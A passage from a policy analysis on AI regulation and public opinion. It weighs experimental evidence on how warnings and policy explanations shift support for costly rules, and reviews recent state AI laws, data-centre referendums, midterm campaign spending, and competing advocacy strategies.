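The difference between those two results may be the most useful finding in the experiment. The positive text changed belief by 21 points and support for subsidies by 15. It described energy savings in buildings, and the subsidy would pay for technology that produces such savings, so respondents had in effect learned that the policy would work. The negative text described a problem but did not suggest that environmental regulation would reduce AI's electricity use.

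Brodeur and colleagues also think the overlap between the positive text and the subsidy may explain the asymmetry. However, the experiment only partly tests the two kinds of information. People may simply prefer subsidies to rules, and neither question mentioned what the policy would cost taxpayers or customers.

The source of the information made almost no difference. Brodeur and colleagues told half the readers of each text that it came from a scientist and the other half that it came from a news article. They did not test a source that many people distrust, such as an AI company or the government, so the result is weak evidence about trust in general.

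The negative text also made people expect to use chatbots less, but it did not put them off AI-controlled thermostats or fridges. These results may be consistent, since the text was about systems such as ChatGPT. The question closest to personal sacrifice was whether people would cancel a paid AI subscription, but only 397 respondents had one, too few for a clear answer.

### Longer and shorter messages

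How much people read may matter. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) showed some Americans a picture and one sentence about AI's dangers, including the end of humanity. Of this group, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who received no message and 59% of those who read a positive sentence.

In May 2024, a different survey experiment tested longer material on 3,165 Americans. A third of the groups received only a short definition of AI. The others also read a mock news article of just over 400 words about either AI's benefits or its risks for jobs, health care, public safety and education. The articles strongly influenced people's beliefs about AI and their support for developing it.

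Respondents to the same survey said how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI, in a question that did not name a cost. Another question was whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. Taken literally, this requirement would delay new products indefinitely, but the question did not mention any product people would have to wait for.

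### Jobs, and experience of using AI

Before ChatGPT, experiments that warned people about losing jobs to automation, a more familiar danger than extinction, had mixed results. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) summarises two of them. Zhang (2022) told people about the risk of automation, either in general or for their own job, which changed their beliefs about the risk but not their policy preferences. In Spain, Gallego and co-authors (2022) found that such information increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers.

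Gallego's finding is encouraging for people who want slower AI development. But it may have arisen because compensation visibly costs taxpayers money, whereas slowing a technology can seem to have no downside until people are told what they would lose. If so, the experiment is evidence that people support regulation in general, but not that they would support it once they knew its downsides.

Haslberger and colleagues tested the effect of using ChatGPT instead of receiving information about AI. In July 2023 they had 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts complete three tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work. They randomly assigned about half of them to use ChatGPT. Those who did were between 7 and 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it.

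Using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their own jobs, but it increased their support for government retraining. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to benefit and wanted to help those who wouldn't. However, support for retraining rose only among men, which this explanation does not obviously predict.

The chatbots of 2023 were much weaker than those of 2026, and people might find it less reassuring to use a system that can do most of their jobs. Still, many people who hear warnings about AI also use it, and a good experience could offset part of a warning's effect.

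### Which warnings people find compelling

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports an October 2025 test of 18 warnings about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Jobs ranked first. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen warnings at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. The aim was to find which warnings would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

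Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, though one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health score. Messages about existential risk scored lowest.

This test ranks the messages, so it cannot show whether any of them works. Participants had to choose a most and a least compelling message, even if every message or no message would have led them to sign a petition. The test had no control group and did not measure whether anybody's views changed. At best, it measures the potential to mobilise people, which is different from getting them to accept a costly law.

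The people who ran the test also have a strategy to defend. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI, and the paper argues for messages about everyday harms. According to the abstract, existential risk performed worst of the themes in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The success of warnings about weapons of mass destruction suggests that people do not reject every warning of catastrophe. They may respond better when they can picture how the catastrophe would happen. Warnings about job losses also succeeded, but they may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the risk with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

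### When the question includes a price

In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did something that most later researchers have not and put a cost in the policy question. They told 2,000 American adults that the United States and China were beginning an arms race in AI. Three quarters of the sample, roughly, also read one of three short news articles:

- an official urged the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead of China
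- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and called for AI to benefit all of humanity

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this might make the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

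Only Musk's warning had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, a decrease Zhang and Dafoe call slight. Average agreement was weak to begin with, so a small shift was a large percentage of it. None of the articles clearly increased support for cooperation.

The warning therefore turned some people against a policy that would increase the danger, but it did not increase support for a costly policy that would reduce it. This result could be due to chance, since the experiment tested six combinations of article and statement, and Hawking's similar warning had no clear effect. The cost was also described vaguely, as a cost to the country, and few Americans in 2018 had any experience of modern AI. Still, this is the only one of these experiments that measured how a warning affected support for a safety policy with a stated cost.

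Zhang and Dafoe noticed that many respondents saw no conflict between investing in military AI and cooperating with China. They conclude that communicating the danger of an arms race also requires explaining the trade-off between these two policies.

### Fear, hope and whether regulation would work

In a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Roniger came closer to comparing the two kinds of information. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes the study, which gave 1,200 Americans messages about existential risk that appealed to fear, hope or both, and compared them with a control group.

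Fear raised people's estimates of the risk the most, and it was a major driver of support for pausing AI development. The hopeful message increased support for regulation the most. It also made people think regulation would be more effective, and Roniger concludes that conveying this effectiveness seems even more important than arousing fear.

The difference between a pause and regulation makes some sense. It is easy to see how stopping something dangerous would reduce the danger, at least if everyone stops, but it is less obvious what a regulator would do.

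However, the messages differed in both emotional tone and what they implied about regulation. Readers may have supported regulation more after a hopeful message because it contained a reason to think regulation works, or because it was less unpleasant to read. Roniger is reluctant to make firm recommendations from this study alone.

Roniger also found that Republicans thought AI was riskier but were less supportive of regulating it. This resembles the experiment on social mobility, in which pessimistic facts increased support for redistribution only among left-wing participants.

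### A design that would separate the two

None of these experiments gave one random group facts about the danger and another group facts about a specific AI law, then asked both whether they would accept its cost. Researchers could do so by copying the four groups of the 20-country climate study, except that the control group would watch neutral films:

| Group | First film | Second film |
|---|---|---|
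| Control | Neutral | Neutral |
| Danger only | AI risk | Neutral |
| Policy only | Neutral | A proposed law |
| Both | AI risk | A proposed law |

All the films would be about three minutes long, so the survey would take everyone the same time and impatient people would be no more likely to quit in one group than in another. The neutral films could cover the history of computing.

The film about AI risk would cover what systems have done in tests, why some experts fear losing control of them and why others disagree. It would not mention any remedy. The film about the law would explain a requirement for independent safety tests before companies release the most powerful systems. It would cover which companies the law applies to, what the tests can and cannot detect, what happens when a system fails, and who would pay. It would not discuss how likely a catastrophe is.

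Before the films, respondents would estimate the chance of serious harm from AI and the share of it that such a law would prevent. Afterwards, they would answer these questions again and say:

- how worried they are about AI
- whether they want more regulation in general
- whether they would vote for this law at a stated cost to their household
- where AI ranks among the issues that decide their vote

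The experiment would randomly set the stated cost at nothing, $10 a month or $40 a month (invented figures). Just before being asked how they would vote, half of each group would also see an advertisement against the law, written by actual opponents. This would show whether an explanation still helps once voters have heard the other side.

Suppose 12,000 people take part, which is not many more than Hoes and Gilardi surveyed. With *n* people in each of two groups and opinion about evenly divided, the smallest difference that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

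2.8 × √(0.5 / *n*)

With 3,000 people per group, the smallest detectable difference is 3.6 percentage points. At any single price, each group has only 1,000 people, and the smallest detectable difference rises to 6.3 points. An effect on the vote at $40 would therefore have to be fairly large to be detected.

The experiment could also show whether a warning works better on people who understand the remedy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the control group would vote for the law, compared with 43% of those who saw only the film about danger and 49% of those who saw only the film about the law. If the two effects add up, 52% of the people who saw both films would vote for it. If 58% would, combining the films has an extra effect of six points. With 3,000 people per group, researchers could reliably detect an extra effect of about 5.1 points. The climate study found no such effect,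 but most of its respondents were already worried.

About six weeks later, researchers would invite respondents to a seemingly unrelated survey that repeated the question about the law, at the same price, to test whether any effect had lasted. If half of the respondents replied, researchers could still detect a difference of about five points between two groups, provided that the films did not affect who replied.

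The results could challenge either side of the debate about public education. If the film about danger raised support for regulation in general but not for the law at a cost of $10 a month, organisations that mainly issue warnings would have reason to change what they do. If the film about the law reduced support, it could be a mistake for advocates of AI policy to explain it to the public, at least until they had a better law.

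That second result is quite possible. For a carbon tax, economists can estimate how much emissions would fall and how much money each household would get back. Nobody has comparable estimates of how much safety tests would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. An honest film would have to include this uncertainty, and some viewers would conclude that the law isn't worth paying for. Supporters and opponents of the law should both approve the script, so that the experiment doesn't measure the effect of one side's advertising.

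Researchers would also have to decide which danger the film describes, since campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction or everyday harms. They could split each group that sees a warning, showing half a film about extinction and the other half a film about lost jobs. Comparing the two halves would test whether the warnings people call most compelling are also the ones that make them vote for a law.

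## What happened when AI rules reached legislatures and voters

Surveys overstated how many people would vote for a carbon tax, and they may do the same for AI rules. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on the most powerful models, dozens of American towns had voted on data centres, and AI companies and their critics had spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections. But citizens had not yet voted on whether to accept a household cost in return for safer AI.

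### The bill that failed and the laws that passed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it held the largest models to strict standards whatever their use, and that smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

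The laws that have passed since then mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing.

| Bill | Status | Main requirements | What an ordinary voter might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly outside audits, no release of unreasonably dangerous models | A late or missing model |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Almost nothing |
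| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Almost nothing |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Almost nothing |

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which also prohibited releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to drop the prohibition and bring the act close to California's law.

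In all four cases, the costs fall first on a small number of developers. The main duties in California and New York apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fines are small for companies of that size. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it fully covers. SB 1047 capped the fine for a first violation that caused harm at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

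As an invented example, if a developer with 20 million paying subscribers spent $20 million a year on reports and audits and passed on the whole cost, each subscriber would pay an extra $1 a year. Washington State's carbon tax would have cost an estimated $266 per person. The effects of SB 1047 might have been easier to notice, because a developer could have had to hold back a model its customers were waiting for, but most people would not have missed a product they had never used.

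The three laws therefore show that legislators will impose rules when a few companies pay for them. They are weak evidence of whether the public accepts costly policy, because the public did not vote on them and pays almost nothing for them. The veto of SB 1047 also does not show that voters would have rejected the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and a few rich companies can sometimes stop a rule that most people would hardly notice.

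Low-cost rules may still make stricter ones easier to pass, as Washington State's clean electricity law seems to have done for its carbon price. Illinois has brought back the outside audits from SB 1047 less than two years after that bill was vetoed. The power to keep a dangerous model off the market would be a much bigger step, and neither California's law nor New York's includes it.

### Votes on data centres

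Citizens have voted directly on one part of the AI industry, the data centres that house its computers. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, reports that in April 2026 Port Washington voted about two to one to restrict future data centres. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14%, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

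On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven, as Trapnell (2026) shows in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Five Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts of power. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, including data centres.

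In referendums on new carbon taxes, unsure voters could keep things as they were by voting no. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) shows that this cannot explain the November results on data centres. Opponents of data centres won 27 times by persuading people to vote yes to a restriction or a statement of opposition, and 13 times by persuading them to vote no to a proposal that favoured building. Voters may still have preferred to keep things as they were, even when that meant voting yes, since the winning side always wanted the town to stay the same.

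The 41 places are not a random sample of the country. In many of them, a measure reached the ballot because residents had already organised against data centres. Some measures also faced little opposition, which is what produces a campaign effect. Governing reports that the Monterey Park measure had no formal opposition and that the developer of the proposed data centre had withdrawn in March. By contrast, Washington's 2018 carbon initiative faced a $31.6 million opposition campaign.

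Dislike of data centres is nevertheless widespread. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a May Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. In an October Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favoured temporarily banning new data centres. At the webinar Mills describes, the law professor Nathaniel Persily said he saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

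### What the towns gave up, and why

A town that turns down a data centre gives up benefits that, according to Trapnell, include jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax revenue. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 households, refusing a data centre that would have paid $5 million a year in property tax means giving up $500 a year per household.

But the household never receives a bill for that $500; it only misses a tax cut or a better school that it might have had. Many voters also expected a data centre to cost them money. Residents of Monterey Park said the one proposed there would cause noise and air pollution and raise electricity rates. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that concerns about electricity rates, water use and job creation crossed party lines. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*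 (Mahoney, 2026) links the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

Politicians evidently thought utility bills were the stronger argument. In the Republican primary for governor of Florida, Byron Donalds spent more than $2 million on an advertisement promising to protect the state from data centres that "jack up utility rates", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

A town that bans a data centre gets the benefits itself, with less noise and less pressure on its water and grid, while everyone else shares the loss if AI progress slows as a result. A local carbon tax is close to the reverse, because the town would pay the whole cost while nearly all the climate benefit would go to the rest of the world. But a local ban would do little to reduce the danger of AI, since the company can build elsewhere.

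Fear of AI may still have influenced these votes. Persily thought broader anxieties about AI affected how people viewed the data centres, although he also warned against dismissing their objections about electricity and water as irrational. In focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, the head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, people called data centres "soulless" and places where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance. The reports of these votes and focus groups do not mention loss of control over AI or human extinction, but nobody appears to have asked voters to choose among all these reasons.

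Information about benefits did not help much in the focus groups. When participants heard that data centres power services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, some replied that those already worked fine and asked why the country needed more. Their reply was reasonable, because the explanation described the benefits of existing data centres when the question was whether to build another.

### Candidates who ran on AI regulation

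The clearest electoral contest over AI rules was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, took opposite sides. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation, while Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

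Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so a vote for Lasher was not a vote against regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautions against treating the result as a simple victory for the industry's money. Fortune (2026) noted soon afterwards that no other race had yet drawn spending from both sides.

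Both networks had good records in other primaries. A news article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu counted 25 winners among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, with two still to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores lost. But a group can raise its success rate by supporting people who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

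Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general election money on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews ran advertisements that called Graham "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about a data centre than about the cost of living.

Such defeats are not clear evidence of what voters think about AI. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. However, about $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto groups, and the elections were bad for Republicans in general. Stan writes that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those backed by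 the safety-funded side.

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication had records of supporting rapid AI adoption. That figure means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. If 80% of them did, the winners and losers would barely differ on AI. Many of the losers also held closely contested seats, where a swing against their party would have hurt them whatever their views on AI.

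Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with less to campaign on. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult races may have been more likely to advertise on the issue.

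Even a voter who cared mainly about AI safety would have struggled to express that by choosing a party. Newsweek rated members of Congress on their AI positions and found a large gap between the parties on data centres but similar average scores on safety and regulation. In a July Pew Research Center survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

### How many votes AI decided

Surveys around the election seem to contradict one another about how much AI mattered. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. But in an October NBC News poll cited by Reason, only 3% called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. In Cygnal's post-election survey on what had driven people's votes, AI came last with 1%.

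These results can all be true, because a voter can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. The exit poll shows that many voters considered data centres a major factor, and the other two surveys show that few people named them as the most important issue.

Reason argues that the low figures understate the issue's importance, because people's main worry about data centres is the price of electricity, so they may answer "the cost of living". That is plausible for data centres, but a person who fears extinction from advanced AI has no reason to give that answer. So AI seems to have mattered in this election largely because of its effect on bills, and the exit poll is weak evidence that voters would give up money for safety.

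People can also want strict rules without voting on them. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. As with the state laws, companies would pay for a crackdown, at least at first. The question did not specify whether customers would later face higher prices or lose a service.

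### The surge of attention in September 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk rose sharply. This was about as good a test of whether warnings produce support for strict rules as ordinary politics is likely to provide, because the warning came from an insider and reached a large audience a few weeks before a national election.

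Polls don't clearly show whether worry rose. Pew's June survey was taken three months too early to show an effect. The Quinnipiac and AP-NORC surveys of late September found a great deal of worry, but worry could have been just as high before the event.

It is also hard to tell whether support for rules changed. The AI Policy Institute's June poll and Quinnipiac's late September poll both found large majorities for safety standards, but their questions and samples differ too much to compare. Support was also so high beforehand that it had little room to grow.

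Quinnipiac did repeat one relevant question, and opposition to a local data centre was seven points higher in September than in March. But Gallup had already found nearly as much opposition in May, so most of the increase may have come before the resignation. Americans had also become more worried over the previous year about AI's effect on the environment, according to an AP-NORC poll reported on 16 September and cited in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

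The evidence on priority is better, because the level after the surge limits how large an increase could have been. If AI was the main reason for 1% of votes in November, any increase that lasted until then was at most about one percentage point, give or take sampling error. A larger increase could have faded within weeks, as the effects of information often do in experiments. Many people may also have moved AI from tenth place to fourth among their concerns, which a question about the main reason for a vote would miss. The 1% therefore does not rule out the top-ten place that ControlAI's plan assumes.

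It would be hard to attribute any of these changes to Coxon, even with perfect polling. Americans were hearing about AI from candidates, super PAC advertisements and neighbours fighting data centres, and many were using it at work. Axios suggests that the industry's own political fundraising had made AI more visible to voters. Any of these could have increased worry about AI or support for rules that autumn.

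The governors of California, New York and Illinois had all signed their laws before September, so the autumn surge in public attention did not produce them. Hardly anyone was choosing a candidate because of AI when the laws passed, which suggests that a rule with almost no visible cost can pass without a large, alarmed public. Whether that attention is enough to pass a more expensive rule depends on what legislatures try next.

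## What the evidence implies for public education about AI regulation

The history of carbon pricing is a better guide to laws that take away an AI system people use at work than to a duty to publish safety reports, which has little in common with a petrol tax. How much advocates of AI rules can learn from climate policy depends on how the two differ and whether each difference helps or hurts the advocates.

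### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI safety rule is easier to pass than a carbon tax because its costs fall first on a few developers, whereas drivers pay a carbon tax the next time they fill up. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner points out that greenhouse gases come from billions of sources, whereas only a few leading labs and perhaps one or two dozen countries matter for AI at present, which might make AI the more tractable problem. But a few rich companies can organise against a law more easily than millions of drivers can. They also have many shareholders. According to the economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out. A rule that badly hurt those companies would also reduce many people's pension savings.

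The drawbacks of an AI rule are also harder to see, at least if the rule applies before a product is released. Few people will notice that a product came out four months late, though they will certainly notice if a regulator withdraws one they rely on. But the benefits are hard to see too. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog post from the time of the 2023 call for a six-month pause, points out that climate advocates can celebrate new jobs and wind farms, while success in AI safety may just mean another year without a catastrophe. Scientists can measure global warming objectively, but they have no comparable measure of AI risk. An AI rule may therefore be easier to pass than a carbon tax but harder to defend when people ask what it has achieved.

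AI regulation has divided political parties less than carbon pricing has. Large majorities of Republicans and Democrats prefer mandatory safety standards to no regulation, whereas Liberals and Conservatives in Saskatchewan were far apart on carbon pricing by 2020. This may be the most important difference for public education, because the Canadians who learned the true size of their rebate had already taken sides on carbon pricing. The difference could disappear quickly if one party championed a particular AI law.

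Compensation is easier with a carbon tax than with a safety test, because only the tax raises money that the government can give back. An energy researcher writing in the magazine Resources suggests other ways to share the gains from AI. One is a "token tax" on the use of AI models, with part of the revenue going into a permanent fund like those Alaska and Norway built from oil. Another is wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paying job.

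These schemes would compensate people for the effects of AI, not for the cost of safety rules, and a fund could even make those rules less popular. The same article notes that communities that produce coal, oil or gas generally support the industry because it brings jobs, royalties and money for schools. People who received a yearly payment from AI profits would have a similar reason to object when a regulator held back a profitable model.

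Climate policy has also benefited from substitutes. A driver can switch to an electric car, and clean technologies are now often cheaper than the ones they replace. *Second Thoughts* doubts that safe AI will ever be economically superior to unsafe AI. That may be too pessimistic, since businesses already have good reason to pay extra for a system that doesn't leak their data, but a system that is safe for its customers may still endanger other people. *Notes from the other existential risk* adds that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. AI developers do promise such benefits, which makes restraint harder to argue for.

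Whether people would see slower AI development as a loss depends partly on what they think AI is doing to their jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that the effects on employment have so far been small and somewhat mixed. Effects on productivity also look small, and most firms use AI lightly or not at all. So most people would lose little from a delay today, and those who fear for their jobs may welcome one, an advantage that carbon taxes rarely had.

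People who want AI slowed down to protect their jobs may not want safety tests. A test for dangerous capabilities does not protect a bookkeeper's job if the model that passes it can still do the bookkeeping. As firms reorganise their work around AI, a delay or withdrawal will deprive more people of something they already have. Washington's voters defended their carbon price once it was in place, and AI users may defend their tools for the same reason.

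Most of these differences favour rules that apply to developers before the public depends on a system. The French and Canadian experience with carbon taxes is probably still a fair warning for a long pause or the withdrawal of a popular model.

### The AI boom in dollars per household

Second Thoughts asserts that the cost of AI safety measures will be trivial compared with the many trillions of dollars needed to deal with climate change. That is plausible for tests and audits, but less so for a rule that stops development, given the size of the AI boom.

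Furman estimates that building and equipping data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. He used the Federal Reserve's large-scale model of the economy to simulate what would have happened without the boom. The effect of the construction is small because most of the equipment is imported, and imports don't add to GDP.

To convert the 0.6% into dollars, start with GDP in the second quarter of 2026, which was $32,475 billion at an annual rate according to the St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*. It then grew at an annual rate of 6.2%, including inflation, according to the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). One quarter of growth at that rate gives

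32,475 × 1.062^(1/4) ≈ $32,970 billion

and 0.6% of this is about $198 billion a year. The St. Louis Fed's *Total Households (TTLHH)* (2025) lists 134.8 million American households, so the boom is worth

$198 billion ÷ 134.8 million ≈ $1,470 per household per year

The data centres account for about half of that. For comparison, median household income was $87,460 in 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026).

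The average household did not receive $1,470, because GDP includes company profits and much of the effect of the stock market boom comes from spending by people who own shares. Some households may even have lost out, since in Furman's simulation the extra demand raises interest rates, which discourages investment in housing.

More importantly, $1,470 is the size of the boom, not the cost of any safety rule. A law that delayed a few models by some months would leave nearly all the data centres running. If the boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, Furman's model predicts that growth would fall by about half a percentage point the next year and a quarter of a point the year after. Furman stresses that this is just one model.

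The figure also isn't an upper limit on the cost of a long pause, because it leaves out productivity gains and anything future systems might do for medicine or science. Opponents would be misusing the number if they said a testing law would cost every family $1,470, and so would supporters if they said stopping AI altogether could cost no more than that.

### Competing ways to build support

Some organisations, such as ControlAI, warn people directly that AI could cause human extinction. Their best argument for doing so is that this risk is why they want strict rules, and voters can hardly judge a ban on superintelligence without knowing what it is meant to prevent. In experiments, such warnings increase belief in the danger. The main objection is that believing in a danger often does little to increase support for costly measures against it. When Zhang and Dafoe tested a safety policy with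 a stated cost, warnings of an arms race did not clearly raise support for it.

*Notes from the other existential risk* makes the stronger criticism that constant messages of doom led to denial and helplessness about climate change. The experiments suggest a milder conclusion, since most climate warnings had small effects and few did clear harm.

Defenders of warnings can reply that a campaign needs activists to call legislators and donors to pay its staff before it needs to persuade the average voter. In the 20-country climate study, the film about impacts increased petition signatures and donations.

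*Notes from the other existential risk* partly supports this reply, despite its criticism of fear. It cites Roman Krznaric's argument that rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement, and ideas ready to replace the old system. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 were crises, but neither led to change proportionate to the problem. According to the essay, AI governance already has plenty of policy ideas and mainly lacks a broad movement.

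Talk of extinction is less certain to recruit activists, since it ranked last of six themes in the Seismic Foundation's test. Even if it did recruit them, they would have to persuade people who found the original warning unconvincing.

Other campaigners prefer to start with job loss, harm to children and other problems close to people's lives. They can point out that people already worry about these things. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites a survey by Anthropic in which 64% named job loss, while AI escaping control came last at 27%. It also reports that a call to action about children drew the loudest applause at a United Nations meeting on AI governance.

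Concern about a particular harm tends to produce support for measures against that harm. A parent who worries about chatbots may want age limits, which could be a good idea but would not stop a model from helping somebody make a biological weapon. Campaigning on job losses is also awkward while their size is so uncertain. The evidence that Carollo and colleagues review does not support the claim that AI has already destroyed jobs on a large scale.

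Explaining a specific policy has the best experimental support. The climate policy film raised support for a carbon tax, and advertisements about how the money would be spent raised the actual yes vote in Washington State. AI rules are harder to explain, though, because nobody can estimate how much a safety test would reduce the danger. Few voters will watch a five-minute film about a licensing procedure, and each new AI law would need its own explanation because people don't readily apply what they learn about one policy to another.

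Who delivers the explanation could matter as much as its content. Endorsements by one party's politicians widened the gap between Democrats and Republicans over I-732, Washington's proposed 2016 carbon tax. Recruiting respected people from both parties to explain AI risk while opinion on AI is still fairly united might prevent a similar split, although I-732 lost despite having endorsements from both parties.

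Politicians also adapt the message to their own causes. In *Seductive Salience*, an essay on AI politics, Leicht writes that Bernie Sanders came to support a pause through his opposition to capitalism, and that Josh Hawley came to criticize AI companies through his opposition to big technology firms. Voters might trust these politicians and come away with quite different ideas of what the problem is.

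Advocates can also change the policy instead of the message, by designing rules whose costs are low, fairly shared or refunded. Second Thoughts notes that climate policy has advanced mainly through a patchwork of standards, subsidies and rebates because carbon pricing was so hard to pass, and it recommends seeking early victories on AI, even small ones. The evidence for this approach is fairly good. State AI laws with almost no visible cost have passed, and in Ghidoni and colleagues' laboratory game, a redesigned reform won far more votes than a tax.

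However, the cheapest parts of a safety law may also be the least effective. Publishing a safety framework costs little, but it does not prevent harm by itself. When a regulator blocks a dangerous model, there is a real cost, which a well-designed law can spread but not remove.

### The case for keeping quiet

Leicht would rather keep some AI policy away from public attention for a while. Leicht argues that once an AI issue becomes prominent, policy depends more on the general political mood than on the merits of a proposal. Most of AI's benefits will be diffuse economic gains that nobody credits to AI, while local disruptions make memorable stories. Once people worry about AI taking jobs, they will blame AI for unemployment that has other causes.

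Leicht accepts that public pressure is sometimes necessary, for example to win large-scale redistribution after job losses. It is also good at blocking policies. Musicians in Nashville and people worried about extinction disagreed about most of AI policy, but they could all oppose a moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks pressure works less well when a rule must be precise and a slightly wrong version could do more harm than good, as with frontier safety rules and international treaties. Leicht argues that experts from industry and the safety movement should negotiate these quietly, and could even use political donations to encourage politicians to talk about something else.

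Some of the evidence fits this view. The state AI laws passed without much public attention, and Washington's legislature adopted a carbon price after voters had twice rejected one. But low public attention can also favour industry. SB 1047 was a technical bill that few voters followed, and it failed after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

Leicht answers that companies should compromise out of self-interest, because refusing will drive safety advocates to stir up public anger and lead to much harsher rules. This warning is sensible, but companies will fear public anger only if somebody can arouse it, so the quiet negotiations Leicht recommends depend partly on the campaigns the essay criticises.

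The preparation Leicht recommends does not require secrecy. People who want to help workers displaced by AI could develop and test good proposals now, so that politicians have more than a slogan to adopt when the issue becomes urgent. Campaigners who raise the alarm could do the same with safety laws. Leicht's complaint that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took up AI safety with a badly designed bill is a reason to have a better one ready.

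### A licensing law as an example

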